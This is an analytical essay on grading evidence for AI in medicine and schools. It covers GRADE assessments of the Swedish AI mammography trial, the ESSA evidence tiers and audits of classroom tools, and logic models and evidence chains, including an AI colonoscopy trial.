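### Grading the Swedish mammography trial

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report one of the largest randomized trials of medical AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to two groups. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk of cancer, and two radiologists read those that scored 10 while one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, according to Lund University. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies it as Transpara 1.7.

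The two most important outcomes here are sensitivity and the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that came to light between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. Sensitivity is the percentage of all these cancers, screen-detected and interval, that screening found. It was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% fewer, with a 95% interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. Those rates come to about 82 and 93 women, based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

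Start with cancer detection. The evidence is randomized, so it begins at high.

- Risk of bias. The radiologists knew whether they had AI, but that is part of what the trial was testing. No reduction.
- Inconsistency. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites two non-randomized studies in which AI raised detection by 17% and 18%. This trial found a rise of 29%. All three point the same way. No reduction.
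- Indirectness. For a hospital in a similar programme that is buying version 1.7 and using it in the same way, there is none to speak of.
- Imprecision. The difference in sensitivity is 6.7 percentage points, and a simple calculation from the published figures gives an interval of roughly 1 to 13. If the claim is that AI improves detection at all, that is precise enough. If the hospital needs at least 5 points to justify the cost, the grade drops to moderate.
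- Publication bias. The trial was registered, had public and charitable funding, and published its main outcome although the difference was not significant. No reduction.

The claim that AI finds a larger share of cancers now has a high grade, but the evidence was less certain at first. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The difference just missed statistical significance, so reviewers could have lowered the grade for imprecision at that stage.

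Finding more cancers helps patients only if early detection improves their outcomes, and some cancers would never have caused trouble. The European panel is reassured that most of the extra cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is weak evidence of benefit, because harmless cancers would also tend to be small and contained. A fall in interval cancers would be better evidence.

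For interval cancers, only imprecision is judged differently among the five criteria. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 41% of the time. The confidence interval runs from about 0.6 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.3 more. A panel that considers 0.3 more per 1,000 an important harm would lower the grade by two levels, leaving low certainty that AI reduces interval cancers. A panel that finds that increase acceptable might lower it by only one. Low seems the better grade because screening missed these cancers, and avoiding such misses is much of its purpose.

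The trial was designed to support a more modest claim, that AI does not increase interval cancers by 20% or more. The upper limit of 18% is below that margin, so certainty in this claim is high, but only barely. By a standard approximation, two more interval cancers among the 53,043 women in the AI group would have pushed the limit past 20%. Schünemann and colleagues ask reviewers to report when a judgement is this close.

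Some reports claimed more than the trial supports. ecancer, for example, wrote that women in the AI group were less likely to be diagnosed with aggressive or advanced cancer in the following two years. The AI group did have fewer larger tumours (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). But the same approximation gives intervals that include no difference for both, and Gommers and colleagues report these figures only descriptively.

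### Grading the newer software

Transpara 2.1 was ready for clinical use in December 2024, 13 months before the trial's final results came out. A hospital that orders the software today after reading the trial will probably get a newer version than the one tested, so it has to decide what grade to give evidence about the older version.

Only indirectness changes, and only the part of it that concerns the intervention. Risk of bias, inconsistency, imprecision and publication bias stay the same, because nothing has changed in how the Swedish researchers ran their trial, how many women took part or what got published.

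To judge whether the effect is likely to differ, the hospital can use *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (2026), in which Larsen, Lee and colleagues ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018. They already knew which of the women had cancer.

| Examinations given the top score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
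|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (737) | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers (200) | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| False alarms (3,071) | 25.2% | 31.4% |
| All examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |

Version 2.1 did better in the first row, but this is weaker evidence than it seems for Larsen and colleagues' suggestion that it might find even more cancers than version 1.7 did in the Swedish trial. Two radiologists had already found all 737 of those cancers without AI, so a higher score mostly shows that the software agrees with them more often. That is still useful, because more of these cancers would now go to two radiologists instead of one. The new version did no better overall on the interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed. It raised 23 of these 200 cancers to the top score and dropped 24 others from it, so the two versions did not flag the same women.

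Nothing here suggests that detection would get worse. But nobody in this study watched radiologists work with version 2.1, and all the images came from one manufacturer's machines. One level off for indirectness seems right:

| Claim | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds a larger share of cancers | High | Moderate |
| AI does not raise interval cancers by 20% or more | High, barely | Moderate |
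| AI reduces interval cancers | Low | Very low |

A reviewer who gave the Norwegian results more weight could keep the first claim's rating at high. A high rating would be harder to justify for the second claim, because the trial result barely stayed within the margin and even a slightly worse version could fall outside it.

The trial's reassuring result on false alarms carries over to version 2.1 less well than its evidence on detection. In both trial groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear. But version 2.1 gave its top score to 189 more of the old Norwegian false alarms than version 1.7 did, and Larsen and colleagues say its effect on recalls is unknown.

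The saving in radiologists' time carries over best. If only examinations that score 10 get two readers, version 1.7 needs about 110 readings for every 100 women, against 200 without AI. That is 45% fewer, close to the 44% the trial measured. Version 2.1 needs about 111. The hospital can work this out from the scores alone, without knowing how radiologists respond to them.

Changing how the hospital uses the software would create a separate gap. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that other researchers have tested AI as an extra reader alongside two radiologists, whereas the trial used it to decide which examinations needed two. A hospital that used version 1.7 as an extra reader would be using the trial's software in a way the trial didn't test.

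Regrading like this takes much less time than a new trial. Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and Devane (2024) recommend using GRADE in full even for rapid reviews, where reviewers take shortcuts in other steps to save time. Comparing the versions was the slow part, and Larsen and colleagues published their comparison more than a year after version 2.1 went on sale.

### Objections to GRADE

Two careful reviewers can give the same evidence different grades, and several steps in the mammography example leave room for this. They can disagree as early as the assessment of bias, where studies have found low agreement between people using RoB 2, a leading tool for randomized trials. Review teams also set their own thresholds. One team counted a study as high risk if a single item was bad, another required two bad items out of seven, and a third required three out of eight. Schünemann and colleagues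 cite evidence that trained raters can grade reliably, but their main reply is that GRADE's merit is making judgements explicit rather than reproducible.

That answer works well for a panel with no stake in the result, but less well for a company grading its own product. The company could make several generous choices, each defensible and openly explained, and end up with a grade two levels too high. *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a letter to the BMJ, says people already use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies. Setting the thresholds before the results arrive, or having someone else do the grading, would leave much less room for generous grading.

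Critics also complain that GRADE undervalues knowledge of how treatments work. Guyatt and colleagues call reasoning from mechanisms "less secure" than direct evidence from patients, with good reason. Early in the covid pandemic, indirect evidence of this kind led to misplaced enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin. But mechanisms matter a lot when reviewers judge indirectness. A laboratory finding was enough to overturn the results of the antibody trials. Laboratory tests of which antibiotics still kill a resistant strain of bacteria can even count as high-quality evidence for choosing an antibiotic.

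The two cases differ in how well people understood the step from laboratory to patient. An antibody that can't neutralize the virus has lost its main way of helping, but nobody had comparable grounds to expect hydroxychloroquine to save lives. The mammography software comparison is somewhere in between. A steep fall in scores would have been a good reason not to buy version 2.1, but the rise that Larsen and colleagues found is weaker evidence in its favour, because a radiologist still has to look at the image and decide.

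Critics also say that the patients in trials differ from those seen in practice. Cerrato and Halamka report that trials in asthma and two other common conditions of the airways included only 5% to 10% of the patients whom doctors routinely treat. One remedy is the pragmatic trial, which recruits ordinary patients through routine records. One such trial compared two doses of aspirin in 15,076 people with heart disease. Under GRADE, the mismatch counts as indirectness but usually doesn't lower the grade, because the relative effect of a treatment seldom differs much between kinds of patient.

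That rule comes from experience with drugs, and it may not hold for software whose effect depends on how people use it. The Swedish trial took women from the ordinary screening programme, so its participants are hardly a problem, but its comparison group may be a problem for places where one radiologist reads each mammogram. AI can't save a second reading there, and nobody can tell from this trial how much it would add to the first.

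## How education grades evidence

American schools grade evidence partly because some of their federal funding depends on it. The Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), a 2015 law, sorts teaching programmes, practices and products into four tiers according to the research behind them. Education Week (2016) traces the top three tiers to an earlier federal grant programme, Investing in Innovation. An AI tutor counts as a product under ESSA, so the tiers already affect some decisions to adopt AI.

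### The four tiers

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* section sets out four tiers of evidence for education programmes. A programme has strong evidence if at least one good experiment found that it significantly improved a relevant outcome. Moderate evidence requires a quasi-experiment, which compares groups formed without random assignment, for example by matching schools. Promising evidence requires a correlational study, which relates use of the programme to results and adjusts for differences between pupils who used it and those who didn't. For the lowest tier, "demonstrates a rationale", a programme doesn't need a proven effect, only good research suggesting it is likely to work and "ongoing efforts to examine the effects".

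The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions that apply to all Department programs* adds requirements on samples and settings. It relies on ratings by the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's service for reviewing research.

| Tier | Study design | Sample | Overlap with the proposed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Experiment that meets the Clearinghouse's standards without reservations | At least 350 people, more than one site | Population and setting |
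| Moderate | Experiment or quasi-experiment that meets them with or without reservations | At least 350 people, more than one site | Population or setting |
| Promising | Either of these, or a correlational study that controls for selection bias | No minimum | None required |
| Demonstrates a rationale | Logic model that cites high-quality research | No minimum | None required |

For the top three tiers, the study must find at least one statistically significant benefit and no significant harm that overrides it. Several small studies can be combined to reach 350 people. An applicant can also rely on one of the Clearinghouse's own reports, which is sometimes easier because a report that finds a "positive effect" needs only 20 people at more than one site to count as moderate evidence.

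Because of the overlap column, a product's tier depends on where and with whom it will be used. A reading app tested in city primary schools may have strong evidence for another city primary school and only promising evidence for a rural secondary school. The U.S. Department of Education's *Using Evidence to Strengthen Education Investments* (2023) confirms that evidence from a different population or setting might meet a lower level. The overlap column covers only part of what medicine calls indirectness, the differences in people and places.

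### What depends on a tier

Under the strictest rule, whatever a school buys with federal money for improving struggling schools must reach one of the top three tiers. Most other programmes accept all four. American Institutes for Research's *Every Student Succeeds Act Evidence Requirements Across Federal Programs* (2019) lists teacher training and student support among these programmes, and for both the requirement applies only where evidence is "reasonably available".

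For competitive grants, by contrast, the Code of Federal Regulations allows the Department to give preference to applications with evidence from the top three tiers, or to hold a separate competition for them. HuffPost's *Evidence and the ESSA*, an early reading of the law, counted seven programmes that would give such applications extra points. The 350-person minimum was written for these competitions. Elsewhere, the Department describes its detailed criteria as an optional guide.

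These rules apply only to federal money, so a school that uses a free chatbot or buys a product with local funds doesn't need any evidence under them.

### How one study gets different ratings

Schools seldom read studies themselves, so they depend on organisations that rate them. The What Works Clearinghouse starts with how well researchers carried out a study. According to American Institutes for Research's *Every Student Succeeds Act Evidence Criteria* (2019), a randomized trial drops to a "moderate" rating if it loses too many participants, and a quasi-experiment drops to "promising" if researchers can't show that its groups were similar at the start.

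Evidence for ESSA, a website that Johns Hopkins University has run since 2017, rates programmes directly against the top three tiers. Its *Standards and Procedures* (2026) also requires that studies come from US schools, date from 2000 or later, compare the programme with usual teaching, and run for at least ten weeks in most subjects. It rejects single-case designs, which follow one pupil or class with and without a programme, although these designs can meet the Clearinghouse's standards without reservations.

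Evidence for ESSA is surprisingly lenient about how pupils are grouped. Pupils in the same class share a teacher, so 20 classes of 25 provide less information than 500 unrelated pupils. Evidence for ESSA can still rate a programme promising if its result is significant only when the analysis ignores this grouping, though it acknowledges that ignoring the grouping overstates statistical significance.

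Two recent AI trials and a hypothetical study show how far the ratings can differ. The table assumes that a US high school wants to use the product and that each study was otherwise sound.

| Study | Federal regulation | Evidence for ESSA |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial of an AI tutor's practice sequence, 770 Taiwanese high school students, five months | Moderate or promising | Not eligible: outside the US |
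| Randomized trial of an AI study platform, 58 US high school students, last test within a week | Promising: too few students | Not eligible: too short, and fewer than 30 students in at least one group |
| Invented quasi-experiment, 400 students in four US high schools, counting only those who took both the first and last tests | Moderate | Promising |

The rating of the Taiwanese trial depends on whether a reviewer thinks a high school in Taiwan is the same kind of setting as one in Ohio. For another Taiwanese high school, it could count as strong evidence. The trial compared two ways of ordering practice problems, and both groups used the same tutor, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, so even a strong rating would not show whether the tutor is better than no tutor.

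A rating can also change without new data. Evidence for ESSA used to rate most quasi-experiments based on existing data no higher than "promising". Since June 2026, that limit has depended instead on whether researchers formed their groups from everyone who took the first test or only from pupils who also had final scores. Some older studies could therefore move up to "moderate" and others down to "promising".

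Neither system requires much agreement between studies. Under Evidence for ESSA's rules, one significant benefit can earn a rating, and results that show no effect don't count against it. Suppose a product that has no effect is tested on ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold. The chance of at least one significant benefit and no significant harm is 0.975¹⁰ − 0.95¹⁰, or about 18%. Real outcomes tend to be correlated, which changes the figure, but a company that measures enough outcomes still has a fair chance of finding a benefit by luck.

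Replication would help, but there is little of it. Jean Stockard of the University of Oregon found that half of the Clearinghouse's intervention reports relied on a single study (reported in Education Week, 2024). Evidence for ESSA does give a badge to programmes with at least two studies in the strong category.

### Products that have changed since the study

Neither the regulation's definitions nor Evidence for ESSA's standards include a rule for products that have changed since researchers studied them. The regulation grades evidence about a "project component", which can be a product, but it doesn't specify how much a product can change before it becomes a different component.

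Evidence for ESSA looks for new studies and re-reviews programmes when its standards change or more research appears, but it doesn't list a new version of the product as a reason for re-review. Programmes must be "currently available to schools in a replicable form". Evidence for ESSA explains this condition as a way to exclude studies with unusual support, such as researchers who tutor the pupils themselves, so it may not exclude an AI tutor whose tested model has been retired, although its wording could be read that way. Evidence for ESSA also labels programmes that are no longer distributed, but that label wouldn't apply to a tutor still on sale under the same name.

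An AI tutor could therefore earn a strong rating with one model, switch to another the following month and keep the rating. This gap in the rules matters little for a printed reading course, which may stay much the same for years, but it matters far more for AI. Anthropic replaced Opus 4.6 after ten weeks, the minimum study length that Evidence for ESSA accepts in reading or mathematics.

The rating could at least show which model version the researchers tested and when, so that schools would know to ask how the model has changed since.

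### Using a product while someone studies it

The lowest tier allows schools to use a product if there is good reason to expect it to work and someone is studying whether it does.

The U.S. Department of Education's *Tier 4* guide illustrates this with a district that wants a science app for pupils in grades 3 to 6. The app is meant to strengthen their "science identity", which earlier research links to how well they later do in science. The district finds no rigorous evidence on the app, so it draws up a logic model, a diagram of the steps through which the app should work. It then tries the app with 100 pupils in four classrooms for eight weeks. Scores improve, but there is no comparison group, so they might have improved without the app.

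In the U.S. Department of Education's *Tier 3* guide, the district offers the app to 100 pupils in two schools as a voluntary activity and compares those who use it with those who don't. Pupils who use the app score higher, even after adjustment for their backgrounds. This is still weak evidence, because children who already like science are more likely to volunteer. Administrators want moderate or strong evidence before they pay for the app in every school.

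The bargain works well in this example because the district keeps its side. But the law's definition sets no deadline or minimum quality for the study, doesn't require publication, and names no one to check that the study is finished. Individual grants can impose their own evaluation requirements.

Other versions of the tier are looser still. The American Institutes for Research accepts a study that is "soon to be under way". The federal regulation on grants doesn't require a study, so a logic model with suitable citations is enough. Evidence for ESSA doesn't list programmes in this tier.

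Frequent updates make the legal definition even easier to exploit. A company that changes its model every few months can truthfully say, year after year, that it is studying the current version. It can meet the definition without ever finishing a study of any version.

Someone could find out how serious the problem is by listing the products in this tier today and counting, two years later, how many have published results, including results that show no benefit.

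### Evidence on AI in schools

Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, reviewed a Stanford University collection of 818 papers on AI in school education and judged that only 20 gave strong evidence about cause and effect. Fourteen of the 20 were about students' use of AI, and none of those was conducted in a US school.

In a November update, Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) added 32 papers published between October 2025 and June 2026, bringing the total to 52. Five of the new papers studied pupils in US schools, but much of the increase comes from universities. Many of the studies are tiny. Several had 20 to 60 participants, far below the 350 needed for strong or moderate evidence. At least three of the new papers tested tools built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

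Schools have adopted AI without waiting for this research. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of middle and high school students said they used AI for school. Among English, mathematics and science teachers, 53% said they used it for teaching.

The evidence in the Stanford reviews also shows that assisted performance and enjoyment are poor surrogate outcomes for learning. Students often do better while they have AI, but the advantage can disappear when they have to work alone. In one trial, 22 programmers at a US university did better with GitHub Copilot than with a human partner, but about a week later, without help, they did no better than the others. Students also tend to enjoy learning with AI, but several studies found greater enjoyment without greater learning.

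The tiers don't fully guard against this. The regulation defines a relevant outcome as whatever the product is designed to improve, in line with the programme's goals. If the stated goal is better essays, a company could argue that essays written with the tool should count. Evidence for ESSA is stricter and rejects tests that match the product's own content too closely.

Averages can also hide harm. In a trial in Türkiye, giving teachers an AI tool had no significant effect on test scores overall. But scores fell among pupils whose teachers had been performing below the median, and pupils' motivation fell as well. The overall result could mislead a school with many struggling teachers.

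### The audit of 150 classroom tools

Instructure (2026), which makes the learning platform Canvas, worked with the nonprofit InnovateEDU to audit 150 widely used classroom tools, chosen using browser data from August to December 2025. For each tool, the auditors recorded the highest tier that a recognised outside reviewer had confirmed.

| Highest tier found | Share of tools built for education |
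|---|---|
| Strong | 2% |
| Moderate | 5% |
| Promising | 14% |
| Demonstrates a rationale | 19% |
| None | 60% |

Among consumer tools that schools also use, only 2% had evidence at any tier.

Forty percent of the educational tools had evidence that met the law's standards, but nearly half of those were in the lowest tier, which doesn't require anyone to have shown that the tool works. Only 21% had a study that found a benefit. Government Technology's *Study Finds Most Common Ed-Tech Tools Not Backed by Evidence* applies that 21% to all 150 tools, but the figure covers only those built for education. The share for all 150 must be lower, because consumer tools did much worse.

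The audit covers classroom technology in general, so it gives no separate figure for AI. It also doesn't show whether a rating applies to the version now in use. Instructure has a commercial interest in the subject. It promotes the promising-tier research behind Canvas in its press release, and its LearnPlatform business sells help producing studies that qualify for a tier.

The Jacobs Foundation, a funder, also found little evidence in an earlier review of 53 school technology companies in its portfolio. *We still don't have enough evidence in EdTech*, by Soleanicov and Hills, reports that only 21% of the companies had carried out a study that could be considered for a tier. Fewer than half of those studies were rigorous enough to earn one, which leaves about five companies.

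### Should there be more tiers for new products?

Andres and Whitmer (2025) argue in *The LEVI training Hub* that the tiers miss important early stages of AI product development. LEVI, the Learning Engineering Virtual Institute, is a research group that aims to double the rate at which middle school students learn mathematics. Its teams need to know whether a product is improving long before it is ready for a trial with 350 pupils.

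Andres and Whitmer propose a grid that sorts evidence by research method and type of outcome. The methods have five levels, from randomized trials down to qualitative studies and modelling. The outcomes include gains in mathematics, engagement and the performance of the AI model itself. Suppose a team shows on a benchmark that its AI tutor now makes fewer mistakes in algebra, and then finds in a randomized trial that pupils use the new version for longer. The benchmark result would go under modelling and model performance, and the trial under randomized trials and engagement, so neither would count as evidence that pupils learn more algebra.

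Under ESSA, both results could support a rationale, but the team would get the same tier with only a diagram and some citations. The grid is more useful here because it shows how far the team has got and what it still has to test. Soleanicov and Hills also want finer ratings for young companies, since four out of five in their sample had no published study.

The best reason to keep the tiers strict is that buyers may not check the details behind a rating. If every benchmark result earned a place on an official scale, almost any company could call its product evidence-based. The audit's headline figure already illustrates the problem, since nearly half of the 40% are products with only a rationale. HuffPost's early reading of the law treated the top three tiers as those for proven programmes, and that distinction is worth keeping.

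Strict tiers also give companies a reason to do better research. When the Jacobs Foundation offered to share the cost of studies that could earn a tier, companies quickly accepted. Soleanicov and Hills attribute this interest to the growing role of tiers in federal funding and district purchasing.

But strict rules about study design can exclude useful evidence. Stockard looked at more than 120 studies of Reading Mastery, a literacy programme, and found that reviews gave more consistent and precise results when they went beyond randomized trials. This is a reason to consider all the good studies of a product, but not to treat engagement as evidence of learning.

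The two systems can coexist if they are used for different decisions. Developers could use the LEVI grid to decide what to test next, and funders could use it to choose which early products to support. Schools should still see a demonstrated effect on learning before they buy a product for every pupil.

### Linking a grade to a permitted use

GRADE leaves the decision to the panel, while ESSA links each grade to a decision in advance. A product with promising evidence can receive school improvement money, and one with only a rationale cannot. Before it starts a study, a company therefore knows what it has to show. OpenAI had no such rule when the White House asked it to hold back GPT-5.6.

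Companies can also tailor their studies to a fixed threshold. They may recruit exactly 350 pupils, or measure ten outcomes and advertise the one that improved. ESSA sets the threshold mainly by funding source, so the same tier can be enough for a trial in one classroom and a purchase for a whole district. The district in the Department's example had a better rule and demanded stronger evidence as the purchase grew.

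The tiers were also designed for efficacy claims. A significant harm can keep a product out of the top three tiers, but a product can enter any of them without evidence that it is safe. A harm that a study is too small to detect therefore doesn't keep the product out.

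## Logic models and evidence chains

A school that wants to know whether an AI lesson planner will help its pupils learn would ideally find a trial that measured learning. Usually there is no such trial, or the trial tested an older AI model. The school can still list the steps by which the planner is supposed to improve learning and look for evidence on each one. A logic model, which the lowest ESSA tier accepts, is a diagram of those steps. An evidence chain also requires evidence for each step.

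### A logic model for a lesson planner

*Measuring Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2025), from the American education nonprofit Bellwether, describes an imaginary school where many teachers are new to the job and spend a lot of time writing lesson plans of uneven quality. The school's leader hopes an AI tool will save them time and improve the plans. Before anyone uses it, she asks teachers how long they spend planning and has department heads rate a sample of plans, so that she has a baseline for later results.

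Her logic model has four parts. Inputs are the tool, the computers, the staff and the time staff need to learn the tool. Activities are what people do with them, here drafting and adapting lesson plans. Outputs are immediate results that the school can count, such as the number of teachers using the tool or of good plans. Outcomes are the changes the school wants, such as better lessons, teachers who stay in the job and pupils who learn more. Bellwether complains that most AI tools for schools are judged on outputs like logins and hours saved.

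Almost any product can have a plausible diagram. It becomes a test only when someone writes down in advance what would count against each arrow:

| Arrow | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|
| Inputs to activities: trained teachers plan lessons with the tool | After half a term, most have gone back to planning without it |
| Activities to outputs: they write better plans in less time | Department heads who don't know which plans used AI pass no more of them than before, or correcting a draft takes as long as writing a plan did |
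| Outputs to early outcomes: better plans make better lessons | Classroom observers see no improvement |
| Early to later outcomes: better lessons help pupils learn | Pupils do no better on an independent test than pupils in similar classes without the tool |

The existing evidence is mostly about the second arrow. Bellwether cites a UK trial in which science teachers who used ChatGPT 3.5 saved about 25 minutes a week on planning, and a survey in which American teachers who used AI monthly estimated that it saved them 2.9 hours a week. The survey covered more tasks than planning, but it also relied on teachers' own estimates. Such estimates can be wrong, as when METR's programmers thought AI had made them faster but it had made them slower. Neither figure is evidence that pupils learn more. The trial in Türkiye described earlier gives reason to doubt that they will, because an AI tool for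 teachers had no significant effect on test scores overall.

The school can check the first two arrows within half a term. If either fails, it can drop the tool without waiting a year for test results.

### The dispute over Bellwether's report

Bellwether thinks schools need logic models partly because AI changes so fast that data can become irrelevant before an evaluation ends. It still calls randomized trials essential and warns that the trials some companies now run in a few classrooms are not rigorous enough to show long-term effects. Vendors told Bellwether that school districts often choose the tools their peers use, which gives companies little reason to pay for studies of learning. Bellwether's *Signals of Quality in AI-Powered Ed Tech Tools* (2026) applies logic models to purchasing by recommending that buyers ask every vendor for a clear account of how its tool is supposed to improve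 learning, even if the vendor can't afford a rigorous study.

The National Education Policy Center, a University of Colorado group that reviews think-tank reports, published a harsh response to Bellwether's 2025 report. Robinson (2025), in *NEPC Review*, agrees that login counts are a poor measure of learning, that schools are vulnerable to marketing and that evaluation should start from a clear theory of change. But Robinson objects that Bellwether did not explain how it chose its interviewees or what it asked them, and that many seemed to come from organisations that might gain if schools adopted AI. Robinson also criticises the report for assuming that schools will adopt AI without considering whether they should.

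These criticisms of the report are fair, but they have little bearing on whether logic models work, unlike Robinson's other objections. Logic models run in a straight line from inputs to outcomes, so they tend to leave out feedback and rival explanations. They can also stay fixed while the school changes. And they usually omit what evaluators call "dark logic", the ways a programme might do harm.

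The objection about rival explanations is right. If a school hires a good head of mathematics in the same year, every link in the logic model may appear to hold even if the tool does nothing. Only a suitable comparison group can rule that out. In one of Bellwether's examples, the company Coursemojo compared its pilot classrooms with the district average, but teachers who volunteer for a pilot may be better or keener than average. The objection that logic models are fixed is weaker, since Bellwether tells schools to collect data regularly and revise their plans.

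The most serious problem is dark logic, the ways a tool could cause harm. Bellwether acknowledges that some tools raise short-term performance at the expense of understanding, but its lesson-planning example includes only good outcomes. A school could add an arrow showing that new teachers who never write a plan may not learn how to, and may then teach worse when the AI's plan doesn't suit the class. In the Türkiye trial, scores fell among the pupils of weaker teachers. A school that had drawn only the arrows it hoped for would have had no reason to look at those pupils separately.

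### How medicine builds evidence chains

The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, an independent volunteer panel, recommends which screening tests and other preventive services American primary care should offer. It prefers trials that randomly assign people to screening or no screening and follow them until some fall ill or die. Such trials are often too small or too short, so the panel draws an analytic framework, which splits the question into parts. Reviewers then usually do a separate systematic review for each part.

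Krist, Wolff and colleagues (2018), in *Update on the Methods of the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force*, list the parts for a screening test:

- Who is at risk of the condition?
- How accurately does the test find it?
- Does treating the people it finds improve an intermediate outcome, such as blood pressure?
- Does treating them reduce illness and death?
- Does improving the intermediate outcome lead to better health?
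- What harm do the test and the treatment do?

Assessors of diagnostic tests use the same logic, which they call linked evidence. They combine studies of a test's accuracy with studies of how doctors respond to the result and trials of the treatment that follows. Suppose a new blood test finds 40 more people with a disease per 10,000 tested than the old one, and doctors treat 30 of them. If trials show that treatment prevents a serious complication in one patient in five, the predicted effect is six fewer complications per 10,000 people tested.

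That prediction assumes the extra 30 patients are like the ones in the treatment trials, but a more sensitive test tends to find milder cases. If treatment prevents a complication in only one of those 30, the benefit is one fewer complication per 10,000, even though every study in the chain was accurate.

Krist and colleagues call this coherence, and many decisions depend on it. The Task Force accepted a chain of evidence for blood pressure screening because the treatment trials had enrolled people like those screening finds. It rejected one for cognitive impairment because the treatment trials had recruited patients from dementia clinics, who already had symptoms.

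A chain of evidence may replace a direct trial if it meets four conditions. Each link must have adequate evidence. The links must concern the same kinds of people and conditions of use. The chain must cover harms as well as benefits. If a link relies on a surrogate outcome, there must be good evidence that changing the surrogate changes the outcome that matters. The Task Force accepted, for example, that preventing falls among older people would improve their health. Krist and colleagues also require at least moderate certainty about the overall net benefit.

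An incomplete evidence chain is sometimes enough to reject an intervention. Trials of surgery on narrowed carotid arteries used skilled surgeons and high-risk patients, and compared surgery with outdated drug treatment. The Task Force therefore treated their results as the most benefit that screening could plausibly bring. Even that benefit would not outweigh the harms, so the Task Force could reject screening for people without symptoms even though it did not know the exact benefit for ordinary patients.

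### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose the school gives the four arrows in its logic model probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, each assuming that the arrows before it hold. The probability that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.30. The chain as a whole probably fails, even though each arrow is more likely than not to hold. Pupils might still benefit by some other route, so the probability that the tool works may be higher than 0.30.

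Multiplying is correct only because each figure already takes the earlier arrows into account. In practice, four different people may each estimate one arrow without thinking about the others. Their figures could then be consistent with a wide range of answers:

| How the failures are related | Probability that all four arrows hold |
|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0 |
| They are independent | 0.30 |
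| They overlap as much as possible | 0.6 |

The arrows fail with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 1. If no two fail together, one always fails and the chain never holds. At the other extreme, the first three fail only when the last one does, so the chain holds whenever the last arrow holds, which is 60% of the time. For a lesson planner, some overlap is likely, because people will stop using a model that writes bad plans. But the school can't assume a particular amount without evidence.

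When the figures are conditional, the arithmetic also helps in deciding what to study next. Raising the weakest link from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise the chain from 0.30 to 0.45, while making the strongest link certain would raise it only to 0.34. Unfortunately, the strongest links are often the easiest to test, as they are here.

High-stakes decisions need very strong links. If a chain has four equally strong links, each must hold with a probability of about 0.987 for the whole chain to hold with a probability of 0.95. GRADE's levels are not probabilities and can't be multiplied, but four links of moderate certainty may well support a conclusion of only low certainty.

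### A chain that failed: AI in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes polyps, including adenomas, which can develop into cancer. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the screen as the doctor works. Because cancers take years to appear, researchers usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

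The adenoma detection rate is a well-supported surrogate for cancer between screenings. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, each one-point rise in the rate is associated with about a 3% lower risk of these cancers. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection*, Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues pooled 44 randomized trials with 36,201 cases and found a rate of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. If the 3% relationship held for AI, this 8-point gain would prevent about 22% of cancers between screenings (1 − 0.97⁸).

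But that relationship comes from differences between doctors. A doctor who finds more adenomas than colleagues do may be more careful, and so also find more of the dangerous ones. Software could raise the detection rate by pointing out tiny growths that would never have caused trouble.

Mangas-Sanjuan, de-Castro and colleagues directly tested a later link in the evidence chain in *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy Detection of Advanced Neoplasias* (2023). They randomly assigned 3,213 people with a positive stool test in Spain's screening programme to colonoscopy with or without AI. Their main outcome was advanced neoplasia, meaning the adenomas and similar growths most likely to become cancer.

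| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with advanced neoplasia | 34.8% | 34.6% |
| People with at least one adenoma | 64.2% | 62.0% |
| Adenomas in the upper part of the colon, per examination | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Flat growths, per examination | 0.56 | 0.47 |

AI helped doctors find more growths, especially ones of 5 millimetres or less, but there was no significant difference in advanced disease. The adenoma detection rate, the surrogate outcome, did not rise significantly either, so the evidence chain was already weak at that step. The confidence interval for advanced disease runs from a relative 8% fewer cases to 10% more, so a modest benefit is still possible. Mangas-Sanjuan and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors were already very good without AI, so the software had less to add. Medtronic, which sells colonoscopy software, paid for the trial, so a bias against AI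 seems unlikely.

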